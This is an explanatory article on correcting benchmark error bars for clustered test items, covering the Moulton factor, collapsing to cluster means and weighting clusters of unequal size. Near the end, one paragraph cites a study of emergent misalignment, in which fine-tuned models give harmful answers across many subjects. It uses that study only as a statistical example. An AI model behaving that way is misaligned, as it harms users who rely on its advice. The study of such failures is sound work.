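# Does averaging benchmark items within clusters give correct error bars when items share prompts, templates, documents or seeds?

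## Why do related items make a benchmark score look too precise?

A language model benchmark is a fixed list of test items, such as exam questions or programming tasks. The main result is nearly always an average, so a model that gets 1,875 of 2,500 questions right scores 75%. A different set of similar questions would have given a slightly different score, so careful evaluators report an error bar with the average. The usual formula for the error bar treats every question as independent evidence, but many benchmarks contain related questions. A reading test may have a dozen questions on one passage, and a multilingual test may have one arithmetic problem in ten languages. A model tends to get such related questions right or wrong together, which makes the usual error bar too short.

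Economists call this overstated precision the Moulton problem, after Brent Moulton, who showed in the 1980s how badly it could mislead researchers using regression. One remedy is collapsing, which means replacing each group of related items with its mean and then analysing the means. How well that works depends on how the items are grouped. The hard case is when groupings cross, as when an evaluator runs the same five prompts on every item.

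### The naive standard error

An error bar estimates how far a score might be from some true value. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) takes that value to be the model's average score over a large unseen population of questions, of which the benchmark's questions are a random sample. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, calls this population the "question universe". On this view, the evaluator wants to know the model's underlying skill, but the score also depends on which questions happened to be sampled.

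The pooled score s̄ is the plain average of n scores. If the scores are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of s̄ is σ²/n. Its square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the pooled score and its target. Computing the standard error as if every response were independent gives the naive standard error, which is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) for right-or-wrong items. A score of 75% on 2,500 questions has a naive standard error of 0.87 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 73.3% to 76.7%.

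The formula σ²/n assumes that items are independent. The variance of a sum includes a covariance term for every pair of items, and the naive formula sets all of these terms to zero. That is reasonable for two unrelated trivia questions, but not for two questions about the same passage, because a model that misreads the passage will probably miss both.

### The Moulton factor

Call a set of items with a common source a cluster, and write the score of item i in cluster j as

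sᵢⱼ = μ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, aⱼ is an effect shared by all items in cluster j (from an easy passage or an awkward template, for example), and eᵢⱼ is noise specific to the item. The effect and the noise are independent and have mean zero, and their variances, σ²ₐ and σ²ₑ, add up to σ². With right-or-wrong scoring, the cluster effect means that each passage has its own success rate, which varies around the overall rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) uses a similar model to generate artificial benchmark data for testing error bars.

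Two items in the same cluster have aⱼ in common and nothing else. Their covariance is therefore σ²ₐ, and their correlation is

ρ = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ)

This is the intraclass correlation, which is also the share of the score variance that lies between clusters. It is zero if passages make no difference to the score, and one if the model answers the questions on each passage either all correctly or all incorrectly.

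Now take G clusters of m items each, so that n = Gm. The variance of the sum of all the scores contains n variance terms, worth σ² apiece. It also contains covariances. Every item has m − 1 companions in its own cluster, each pairing adds ρσ², and items in different clusters add nothing. The total is nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² turns the variance of the sum into the variance of the average:

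Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets is the Moulton factor, the ratio of the true variance to the variance calculated by assuming independence. The true standard error is the naive one multiplied by the square root of this factor. With clusters of ten items and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the true standard error is 1.67 times the naive one. At ρ = 1 the factor is m, and the n items give no more information than G independent items would.

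The same variance also equals σ²ₐ/G + σ²ₑ/n, a form that is perhaps more useful to someone building a benchmark. Adding questions about the same passages shrinks only the second term, because the first depends on the number of passages, G.

Real clusters are seldom equal. In a cluster of mⱼ items each item has mⱼ − 1 companions, so the big clusters contribute far more than their share of covariances. Adding these up over all the clusters gives the factor

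1 + ρ × [Var(m)/m̄ + m̄ − 1]

where m̄ is the average cluster size and Var(m) the variance of the sizes. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, a standard survey of the econometrics, credit this version to Moulton. (The Miller of that pair is Douglas Miller, an economist; the author of the language-model paper is Evan Miller.) The extra term can matter a good deal. If half the passages have 2 questions and half have 18, the average is still 10, but the multiplier on ρ rises from 9 to 15.4, and with ρ = 0.2 the factor goes from 2.8 to about 4.1.

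The cluster effects have mean zero, so under the model above the expected pooled score is μ whatever the value of ρ. An evaluator who ignores the shared passages reports the same 75% as one who accounts for them, but overstates its precision.

### From household surveys to wage regressions

Survey statisticians met the problem first, because interviewing several households in one district is cheaper than sending interviewers all over the country. In his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, Leslie Kish named the ratio of variances the design effect. For a sample of equal clusters, it is the factor derived above. Kish also defined the effective sample size as the number of independent observations that would give the same precision, which is n divided by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies this idea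 to language models used as text classifiers, adjusting for effective sample size when the same person wrote several of the test texts.

Economists came to the formula through regression. Kloek (1979), in *OLS Estimation in a Model Where a Microvariable Is Explained by Aggregates*, a working paper that the journal *Econometrica* published in 1981, grew out of comments on a study of Canadian wage contracts. That study explained the wage change in each contract by national figures such as unemployment, and the national figures are identical for every contract signed in the same period. Kloek proved that with equal groups the ordinary regression estimate is as good as the more elaborate one that takes the correlation into account. The usual formula for its variance, however, leaves out the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ. (It also underestimates σ² itself, but with many observations this second error is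 small.) Kloek tabulated the number by which a researcher would have to multiply the printed standard errors:

| Group size m | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 30 | 1.57 | 1.97 | 2.61 | 3.11 | 3.94 |
| 50 | 1.86 | 2.43 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.05 |

Kloek warned that the error may be serious once ρ times m exceeds two or three. That threshold seems lenient, because at m = 10 and ρ = 0.2 the product is two and the printed standard error is already 40% too small.

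In *Random group effects and the precision of regression estimates* (1986), Moulton examined several empirical examples and found that the assumption of independent errors was usually incorrect, often making the standard errors substantially too small. In *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables* (1990), Moulton regressed individual workers' wages on characteristics of their states, including some that should have been irrelevant to wages. Cheah (2009), in *Clustering Standard Errors or Modeling Multilevel Data?*, lists abortion rates, death rates, newspaper circulation and a random number for each state among the irrelevant variables. Several of them were statistically significant, including the random number. Cheah repeated the exercise on 81,588 workers from a 2003 survey, drawing a new random number for each state a thousand times. The random number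 was significant under the ordinary test in well over a quarter of the draws.

Moulton's example is famous because a small correlation had a large effect. In Cameron and Miller's account, there were 18,946 workers in 49 states, or about 387 per state, and the correlation between the errors of two workers in the same state was only 0.032. Most researchers would ignore a correlation that small. But 1 + 386 × 0.032 is about 13.3, and its square root is about 3.7, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the ones from ordinary regression. For estimating the effect of a state-level variable, the 18,946 workers provided only as much information as about 1,400 independent ones. Even 1,400 is too high, because the calculation uses the average state size, and any variation in size increases the factor.

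A benchmark score is an average, and it may not be obvious why a result about regression coefficients should apply to it. The general version of the factor in Cameron and Miller is approximately

1 + ρₓ × ρᵤ × (m̄ − 1)

where ρᵤ is the correlation of the errors within a cluster, the same thing as ρ above, and ρₓ is the within-cluster correlation of the explanatory variable. A state's unemployment rate is the same for everyone in the state, so ρₓ = 1 and the factor applies in full. A variable that is as mixed within each state as across the whole country has a ρₓ near zero, and its naive standard error is about right. An average, meanwhile, is the simplest regression there is. Its only explanatory variable is the number 1, repeated for every item, and the fitted coefficient is s̄. Miller's appendix derives the standard error of a benchmark score in just this way.

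A constant has the same value throughout every cluster, so ρₓ = 1 here too. In a regression without an intercept, ρₓ depends on the products of x-values within clusters relative to their squares, and that ratio is 1 when every x is 1. (An ordinary correlation coefficient is undefined for a constant.) The full Moulton factor therefore applies to the mean of a benchmark, as it did to Moulton's state-level variables.

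### Measured inflation in language-model evaluations

Miller brought the correction to a wide audience in AI evaluation. The formula in that paper does not ask for ρ at all. It starts from the naive variance and adds, for every pair of different items in the same cluster, the product of their deviations from s̄, with the whole sum divided by n². These are the covariance terms that the naive formula sets to zero, now with values from the data. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic models on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems in several languages. The standard errors are in points on a 100-point scale:

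| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Naive | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

MGSM has clusters of ten, one problem in ten languages, so ρ is easy to calculate. Squaring the ratio of 1.88 gives a Moulton factor of 3.53, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 gives a ρ of about 0.28. The 2,500 questions give roughly the same precision as 700 independent ones. More translations would hardly help, because with 250 problems and this ρ, even an unlimited number of equally correlated languages could not raise the effective sample size above about 890. For a model that scores 75%, the interval is about 3.2 points either way after accounting for clustering, compared with 1.7 for the naive interval.

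RACE-H is only slightly affected because it has three or four questions per passage and a ρ of roughly 0.1. DROP averages sixteen questions per passage, and its ratio would imply a ρ of about 0.54 if every passage had the same number of questions. The implied ρ would be lower if the number varied. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave naive intervals for tests of this kind, and Miller commented that they were probably too narrow.

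A clustered standard error is itself an estimate, so a more direct check is to assemble many small benchmarks and measure how much their scores vary. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports such a check on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. For benchmarks of a hundred items, with ten variants of each of ten templates, the naive standard error was about 3.4 points, but the scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Multiplying the naive standard error by 2.77, the square root of the Moulton factor, gives 9.4, very close to the observed value. The naive 95% intervals contained the true value only 54% of the time.

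When the hundred items came from a hundred different templates, the same intervals contained it 99% of the time. This is above 95% because draws without replacement from a limited pool vary less than the naive formula implies. A multiplier of 2.77 means a ρ of about 0.74, far higher than MGSM's. This is plausible because a model that can solve one variant of a template can usually solve the next, whereas a translation adds its own difficulty.

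Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, gave 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers provide about as much information as 407 independent ones. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) tested whether models talk down to disabled people by asking the same base questions under many user profiles, and the correlation between answers to the same base question was 0.45.

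Safety tests can show the same pattern. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where only four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. On one of those four, about half of the sampled responses showed the problem, far above the overall rate, so failures on the same prompt are hardly independent.

Other benchmarks have only a few very large clusters, and there even a small correlation matters, as Moulton showed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, as clusters of about 859 items each, and analyzes the difference between two models' scores on each item. The median ρ over nine pairs of models was 0.001, and even that gives a design effect of 1.88. One pair had a ρ of 0.036, close to the figure in Moulton's wage data,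 and a design effect of 31.5. With only 14 clusters, these estimates of ρ are shaky, so the larger one in particular deserves some caution.

A published ρ can also be the wrong quantity. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with 5,180 questions generated from 118 expert-written rules, about 44 per rule. Its intervals are 3.2 times as wide when the unit is the rule rather than the question, which implies a ρ of about 0.2. But the paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.896 and an effective sample size of about 130, which would make the intervals more than six times as wide. The paper acknowledges this gap by calling the larger figure a looser bound.

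The spread of accuracy across rules supports the smaller value of ρ. Its standard deviation averages 0.222, which, after allowing for chance, implies a ρ of about 0.24 for a model that gets 75% of questions right. A ρ of 0.896 would need a standard deviation above 0.4. The 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average over all its questions, mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which is 0.92 when m is 44 and ρ is 0.2. That statistic is valid, but it should not be used in the Moulton factor, where it reduces the effective sample from roughly 500 questions to 130.

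## What does collapsing to cluster means correct?

An evaluator who wants to use the Moulton factor needs a value for ρ, and the DiagnosticIQ figures show how easily a wrong one can slip in. Collapsing reaches the same standard error without ρ. With G clusters of m items each, it takes four steps:

1. Average the scores within each cluster. This gives G cluster means, ȳ₁ to ȳ_G.
2. Average the cluster means. With equal clusters the result is the pooled score s̄. (With unequal clusters it usually isn't, which is a separate problem.)
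3. Find the standard deviation of the cluster means, S = √[Σⱼ(ȳⱼ − s̄)²/(G − 1)], and divide it by √G. This is the standard error.
4. For a 95% interval, go t standard errors either way, where t comes from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 3.18 for four clusters, 2.26 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred.

After the first step, the evaluator no longer uses the individual items. MGSM becomes a list of 250 numbers, one for each arithmetic problem, which they treat as a sample of independent observations.

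Under the previous section's model, each cluster mean has variance σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ/m. The means are independent, so the average of G of them has variance σ²ₐ/G + σ²ₑ/n. This is the true variance of s̄ derived in that section, and S²/G is an unbiased estimate of it. The correlation between items is still accounted for because it adds to the spread among the cluster means, which step 3 measures directly.

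The correlation within a cluster also need not follow the simple model. Neighbouring questions on a passage may be more alike than distant ones, or some passages may produce strong correlation and others hardly any. These differences affect only the spread of the cluster means. Collapsing requires only that the clusters be independent of each other.

### A four-template example

Suppose a benchmark has four templates with five items each, and a model gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 of them right. The pooled score is 10/20, or 0.50. The cluster means are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.0, and their squared distances from 0.50 add up to 0.68. Dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives S = 0.476, and dividing that by √4 gives a standard error of 0.238.

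| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, 20 items | 0.115 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Collapsed, using 1.96 | 0.238 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| Collapsed, using t with 3 degrees of freedom | 0.238 | −0.26 to 1.26 |

(The naive figure uses n − 1 in the sample variance. The shortcut √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) gives 0.112.)

The last interval includes impossible scores below 0 and above 1 because the t method treats the cluster means as draws from a normal distribution, which has no limits. Cutting it off at 0 and 1 leaves every possible score, so the interval rules out nothing. This is more reasonable than it looks, because the model scored near 1 on two templates and near 0 on the other two, which is not much more informative than getting two questions right out of four. The standard exact interval for two successes in four trials runs from 0.07 to 0.93. The t interval is therefore somewhat too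 wide here, but the naive one is far too narrow, and no method could have produced a useful answer from four templates.

### The cluster-robust formula

Most statistical software handles clusters without collapsing anything. It keeps all n scores and computes a cluster-robust standard error, which for a mean is the square root of

V = (1/n²) × Σⱼ [Σᵢ(sᵢⱼ − s̄)]²

In words: add up the deviations from s̄ within each cluster, square each cluster's total, add the squares and divide by n². Squaring a total produces the product of every pair of deviations in the cluster, so this is nearly the same formula as the pairwise sum that Miller applied to DROP and MGSM. (The versions differ only in whether the naive part has n or n − 1 below the line.)

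With equal clusters, the formula and collapsing are the same calculation. The deviations in cluster j add up to m(ȳⱼ − s̄). Substituting this, and writing n as Gm, gives

V = m² Σⱼ(ȳⱼ − s̄)² / (G²m²) = Σⱼ(ȳⱼ − s̄)² / G²

The collapsed variance is S²/G, which is Σⱼ(ȳⱼ − s̄)²/[G(G − 1)]. Dividing it by the cluster-robust variance V gives G/(G − 1), which doesn't depend on the item scores. In the four-template example, V is 0.68/16, so the cluster-robust standard error is 0.206. Multiplying by √(4/3) gives the collapsed standard error, 0.238.

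The collapsed version is the better estimate of the two. The formula for V measures deviations from s̄, which is computed from the same clusters, so the deviations come out slightly too small. With a single cluster they sum to zero, and the formula would give a standard error of zero. Cameron and Miller give the correction used in the statistics package Stata, which for a plain mean is exactly G/(G − 1). Regressing the scores on a constant in Stata, clustering by template, therefore also gives 0.238. Stata's basic regression command also uses the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, but its command for panel data uses 1.96, so Stata can produce either of the last two intervals in the table. With MGSM's 250 clusters these differences don't matter in practice, since the correction changes the standard error by 0.2%.

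Cameron and Miller also point out that each cluster's squared total in the formula is a very poor estimate of that cluster's own covariances, because it comes from a single draw. The sum is reliable only when it averages over many clusters. Collapsing makes this limit obvious, because the analyst can see that the data set has only four numbers.

### Why the t distribution, and when it is exact

Donald and Lang (2007), in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data*, studied the case of few groups, which is common in economics when a policy varies only between states. They showed that the usual theory for standard errors, which assumes that the number of groups grows to infinity, is a poor approximation when that number is small. They also showed that the t-statistic follows a t distribution exactly in some cases, and proposed simple two-step estimators for those cases.

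Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) explain the argument in their lecture notes *Cluster and Stratified Sampling*, using a regression with one explanatory variable that is constant within each group. When the groups are equal in size, regressing the individual outcomes and regressing the group means give the same coefficient. Adding members to a group only makes its mean more precise, so the data effectively contain G observations, where G is the number of groups. If the group effects and the individual noise are each normal with constant variance, the group means are independent normal observations with equal variances, as the textbook t test requires. The test is then exact, with G − 2 degrees of freedom because the regression estimates an intercept and a slope. A benchmark average estimates only an intercept, so its test has G − 1 degrees of freedom.

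Equal variance is the easier assumption for benchmarks to meet. If the clusters are the same size and are drawn at random from one pool, their means have the same distribution and so the same variance. Unequal sizes break this, since a mean of 2 items is noisier than a mean of 18. But Imbens and Wooldridge note that the difference hardly matters when the cluster effects are much larger than the remaining noise.

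Even where the variances do differ, the test is safer than Donald and Lang's conditions suggest. Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, build on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely. It shows that for independent normal observations, whatever their variances, the ordinary two-sided t test at the 5% level never rejects a true hypothesis more than 5% of the time. It may reject less often, particularly with four or eight groups. In the cases Ibragimov and Müller computed for sixteen groups, the rate did not fall much below 4%. They also justify a form of collapsing that financial economists have used since the 1970s, with years as clusters, in which they run a separate regression for each year and then apply a t test to the yearly coefficients.

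The normality assumption is harder to defend. Averaging many items makes the noise part of a cluster mean roughly normal, but it doesn't change the cluster effect, which is the same for every item in the cluster. When a model either masters a template or fails it, the cluster means pile up near 0 and 1, as they do in the example. The theorem extends to a family of non-normal distributions, including many with heavy tails, but all of them have a single central peak, unlike these cluster means. With a few hundred clusters, the central limit theorem makes the average of the cluster means close enough to normal, but four clusters are too few.

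Imbens and Wooldridge raise a more basic objection to Donald and Lang's method. With two treated groups, two untreated groups and a large sample from each, every group mean is precise and close to normal, yet the method uses a t distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose 95% multiplier is 4.3. Imbens and Wooldridge question why this is necessary. The answer depends on whether the groups represent others that could have been chosen. If the four templates in the example were the only ones of interest, the differences between them would be part of the result, and only the noise within templates would count as error. The standard error would then be 0.071, lower than even the naive one. Someone who wants to know how the model would do on other templates needs the standard error of 0.238.

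### Averaging at the wrong level

Collapsing fails if the averages are still correlated with one another. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, showed this with placebo laws. They used the wages of about 540,000 American women from 1979 to 1999. For each law, they picked 25 of the 50 states at random and a starting year between 1985 and 1995. They then estimated the law's effect by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in wages in the chosen states with the change in the others. Because the laws were fictitious, a sound test at the 5% level should have found an effect about 5% of the time. On the individual data, the ordinary test found one 67.5% of the time.

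Averaging the women in each state and year produced 1,050 cells of about 500 women each, but the test still rejected in about 44% of trials. Keeping the individual data and clustering by state-year cell also gave 44%, as expected from the algebra above. Both corrections were badly wrong because the 21 cells from one state were far from independent. A state with unusually high wages in one year tends to have them the next year too, and the correlation was 0.51 between adjacent years and still 0.33 between years three apart.

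Bertrand and colleagues then averaged again, leaving each state with one figure for the years before the law and one for the years after. For this test they built artificial data sets by drawing whole states at random from the real data, and they adjusted the t-statistic for the small number of observations. The false alarms almost disappeared:

| States | Ordinary test on state-year cells | Before-and-after averages |
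|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 39% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 44% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 38% | 6.8% |

Averaging weakened the test. When they added a real 2% effect to the wages, the test on averaged data detected it in only 16% of trials with 50 states and 6.5% with ten, hardly more often than it raised false alarms. Clustering by state on the yearly data detected the effect more often, in 27% and 12% of trials, but with ten states it also raised false alarms 8% of the time.

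Their survey suggests that many researchers did not correct for grouped errors at all, even at the wrong level. Of 92 published difference-in-differences studies, 80 had a potential problem with grouped errors, and only 36 dealt with it by clustering or averaging.

The equivalent mistake in a benchmark would be to average the questions within each passage when several passages come from the same document. If the document affects the score, the passage means are correlated, so the scores have to be averaged within each document instead.

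### What averaging throws away

Collapsing equal-sized clusters loses no information about the average score. Imbens and Wooldridge observe that with equal-sized groups, the pooled data, the group means and a random-effects model, which estimates the cluster variance explicitly, all give the same estimate. But collapsing removes any comparison between items in the same cluster. Averaging each MGSM problem over its ten languages gives a good standard error for the overall score, but you can't use the 250 averages to check whether the model is worse in Thai than in French.

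The remedy is to collapse each problem to one difference, its French score minus its Thai score, and apply steps 2 to 4 to the 250 differences. The effect of the problem, aⱼ, is in both scores, so it cancels. If each score has variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Treating the two sets of scores as independent would give 2σ², which makes the naive standard error too large here. With the ρ of about 0.28 implied by Miller's MGSM figures, and accuracy near 75%, the naive standard error would be 3.9 points, while the correct one is 3.3.

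This agrees with the general factor in the previous section, 1 + ρₓρᵤ(m̄ − 1). Each problem has one French and one Thai item, so if one item is French the other is not. That makes ρₓ equal to −1 and the factor 1 − ρ. Bertrand and colleagues' before-and-after averages work similarly, because their regression includes an effect for each state and so uses only the change within it. The same method also works for comparing two models on the same items.

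Collapsing also hides how much of the variance of the cluster means comes from differences between clusters (σ²ₐ) and how much from variation within them (σ²ₑ/m), which matters to people who build benchmarks. Separating the two requires the item scores. In the four-template example, the variance within templates is 0.10, which contributes 0.10/5 = 0.02 to the variance of a cluster mean. The total variance is 0.227, so about 0.207 comes from the templates themselves. Writing an unlimited number of items for the same four templates would only reduce the standard error from 0.238 to 0.227.

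### Repeated answers to one question

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Many evaluators therefore ask each question several times. Averaging the K answers to each question before computing the standard error is collapsing with m = K. Miller recommends this and warns against computing one standard error from all the answers to all N questions as though they were independent. That standard error does not approach the right value as the number of questions grows.

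Let xᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. The variance of xᵢ across questions takes the place of σ²ₐ, and the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), the randomness of a single answer, takes the place of σ²ₑ. The variance of the benchmark score is then

[Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))/K] / N

Only the second term depends on K. The variance with K answers per question is ρ + (1 − ρ)/K times the variance with one answer, so it can never fall below ρ times the single-answer variance. In the study of whom language models name, where ρ was 0.258, five answers per prompt would reduce the variance to about 41% of its single-answer level, and no number of answers could reduce it below 26%.

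Miller works through a case in which the chances xᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6, so ρ is one third. A second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half and six by five ninths. The limit is two thirds. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per question | Averaged by question | All answers treated as independent |
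|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No limit | 0.91 | 0 |

Most of the benefit of running the model again on the same questions comes from the first four or six answers, so the last column does not mean that an evaluator can reach any precision this way. New questions help more, if they are available. A thousand answers to new questions cut the variance by half, compared with a third for a thousand more answers to the old ones.

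For tests where the model's first word is its answer, Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. This gives xᵢ directly and is as good as averaging an unlimited number of answers, but it does not work when the model reasons at length before answering. Miller advises against setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero so that it always gives its most likely answer. On a true-or-false test where xᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this turns every xᵢ above one half into 1 and every xᵢ below into 0, so the variance across questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error on 1,000 questions is then 1.58 points, the same as with one random answer per question, and more answers will not reduce it.

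Some safety researchers already treat the prompt, rather than the single answer, as the unit of inference. Nadaf (2026) does this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which studies models that start giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice about one. In the main experiment, a second model judged 27.7% of 2,100 answers to be misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would have given an interval from 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide. The answers came from only 83 prompts. Over three training runs, eight core prompts supplied 1,200 answers and the other 75 supplied 900, so the eight core prompts carry 57% of the weight if every answer counts equally.

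## Does the mean of cluster means estimate the same thing as the pooled score?

Collapsing each cluster to its mean changes the error bar, and it also changes the score if the clusters differ in size. Suppose a benchmark has one template with 100 items, on which a model gets 90% right, and nine templates with 10 items each, on which it gets 50% right. The model has answered 135 of the 190 items correctly, so the pooled score is 71.1%, but the mean of the ten template means is 54%.

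Both calculations are correct. The large template has 53% of the weight in the pooled score and 10% in the mean of means. The weights also differ when an evaluator samples some prompts more heavily than others. In Nadaf's experiment on misaligned answers, each core prompt supplied 150 answers and each other prompt supplied 12. Averaging by prompt would cut the core prompts' combined weight from 57% to just under 10%.

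### Per-item and per-cluster targets

The mean of cluster means and the pooled score estimate different quantities. Suppose the benchmark's clusters are a random sample from a large population of clusters, and let M be the size of a cluster and p the model's success rate on its items. As the number of sampled clusters grows, the mean of cluster means converges to the per-cluster target, E(p), which is the expected success rate on a cluster picked at random. The pooled score converges to the per-item target, E(Mp)/E(M), which is the expected success rate on an item picked at random from all the clusters in the population.

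Because E(Mp) = E(M)E(p) + Cov(M, p), the gap between them is

per-item − per-cluster = Cov(M, p)/E(M) = r × [SD(M)/E(M)] × SD(p)

where r is the correlation between a cluster's size and the model's success rate on it. The targets coincide if size is unrelated to difficulty, so that r = 0. They also coincide if all clusters are the same size, or if the model does equally well on all of them.

In the example, r is 1, the cluster sizes have a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 27, and the success rates have a standard deviation of 12 points. The gap is therefore 1 × (27/19) × 12, or about 17 points. If r were 0.3, the standard deviation of the sizes were half their mean, and the success rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap would be 3 points, which still matters when two models have similar scores.

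Cluster size may correlate with difficulty. A long passage supports more questions and may also be harder to read, and a template writer can probably think of more variants of an easy problem than of a hard one.

### Informative cluster size in randomised trials

Statisticians call a link between cluster size and outcome "informative cluster size". They have studied it most in trials that assign a treatment to whole schools or villages. Bugni, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes*, give an example in which averaging over schools and averaging over students lead to opposite conclusions. Half the schools in a state have 40 students and half have 10. A programme raises the outcome by 1 for every student in a big school and lowers it by 2 for every student in a small one. The average effect per school is −0.5, so the programme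 looks harmful, but the average effect per student is +0.4 because four fifths of the students are in big schools.

The pooled estimate may match neither the per-school effect nor the per-student effect. If the researchers test 10 students in each big school and 5 in each small one, pooling all the tested students gives an effect of zero. Other sampling plans would give anything from about −1.7 to 0.93. According to Bugni and colleagues, the pooled score estimates the per-school effect if the same number of students is tested in every school, and the per-student effect if the same fraction is tested.

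This problem is worse for benchmarks, because a cluster often has no natural size. A school has a definite number of students, but a script can generate ten items or ten thousand from one template. The pooled score then depends on a setting in the script, and the per-item target doesn't correspond to anything outside the benchmark. Per-item weighting makes more sense when the number of items in a cluster reflects how often that kind of request comes up in real use, as it would if the items were a random sample of user requests.

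Bugni and colleagues surveyed every article with a cluster-randomised experiment in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* from 2018 to 2022. Most articles did not explicitly discuss which of the two average effects they meant to estimate. In as many as a third of the experiments, the analysis and the sampling plan together did not necessarily recover either effect.

### Which weights give the smallest error?

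If size is unrelated to difficulty, both averages aim at the same number and an evaluator can simply use the more precise one. Under the model from the first section, the mean of a cluster of m items has variance σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. The most precise weighted average gives each mean a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance, which is

m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ = 0, a cluster's weight is m, its number of items, and the weighted average is the pooled score. If ρ = 1, every cluster has weight 1, and the weighted average is the mean of cluster means. For values of ρ in between, the weight approaches 1/ρ as the cluster grows. With ρ = 0.1, a template with a million items gets no more weight than ten independent items.

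For the ten templates above, the weights and the scores they produce are:

| ρ | Weight of the 100-item template relative to a 10-item one | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 71.1% |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 65.1% |
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 58.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 56.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 55.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 54.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 54.0% |

With these cluster sizes, the mean of means, which weights clusters equally, has a smaller variance than the pooled score once ρ exceeds about 0.019. At ρ = 0.2, the pooled score has 2.4 times the variance of the mean of means, which is within 1% of the lowest possible variance. In Miller's reading and arithmetic benchmarks, ρ was roughly 0.1 or higher.

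In the last column of the table, the score falls by 17 points as the assumed ρ rises, even though the model's answers are the same in every row. If cluster size is related to difficulty, the precision-weighted average estimates neither the pooled score nor the mean of cluster means, and what it does estimate depends on ρ. Random-effects models use weights of this kind, so an analyst who fits one to clusters of unequal size may report 56.5% without having chosen that weighting. Cameron and Miller add that such models are more efficient than ordinary regression only if they describe the correlation within clusters correctly.

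Economists debated these weights for regressions on group averages, such as the mean wage in each state. They usually weighted each average by the size of its group, which for a benchmark score gives the pooled score. Dickens (1990), in *Error Components in Grouped Data*, argued against this practice. Size weights are right if individual errors are independent, because the variance of a group mean is then inversely proportional to group size. But researchers usually group people by an observed characteristic, and people who share it probably share unobserved ones too. In large groups the shared part of the error dominates, so the means all have nearly the same variance, and weighting by size makes the error variances unequal instead of equalizing them. With ρ = 0.2, a mean of 10 items has only 1.35 times the variance of a mean of 100, whereas size weighting assumes a ratio of ten.

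Dickens softened the subtitle of *Error Components in Grouped Data* from "Why It's Never Worth Weighting" in the working paper to "Is It Ever Worth Weighting?" in the journal. The working paper recommends plain unweighted regression in many situations. For the others, it proposes estimators that first measure the shared component, including one for grouped yes-or-no data, which most benchmarks produce.

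Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015) take up the question more broadly in *What Are We Weighting For?* and accept Dickens's point about precision. They advise researchers to test whether the variances differ instead of assuming they do. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes one of their examples, from earlier work by Lee and Solon, in which weighting made the estimates less precise.

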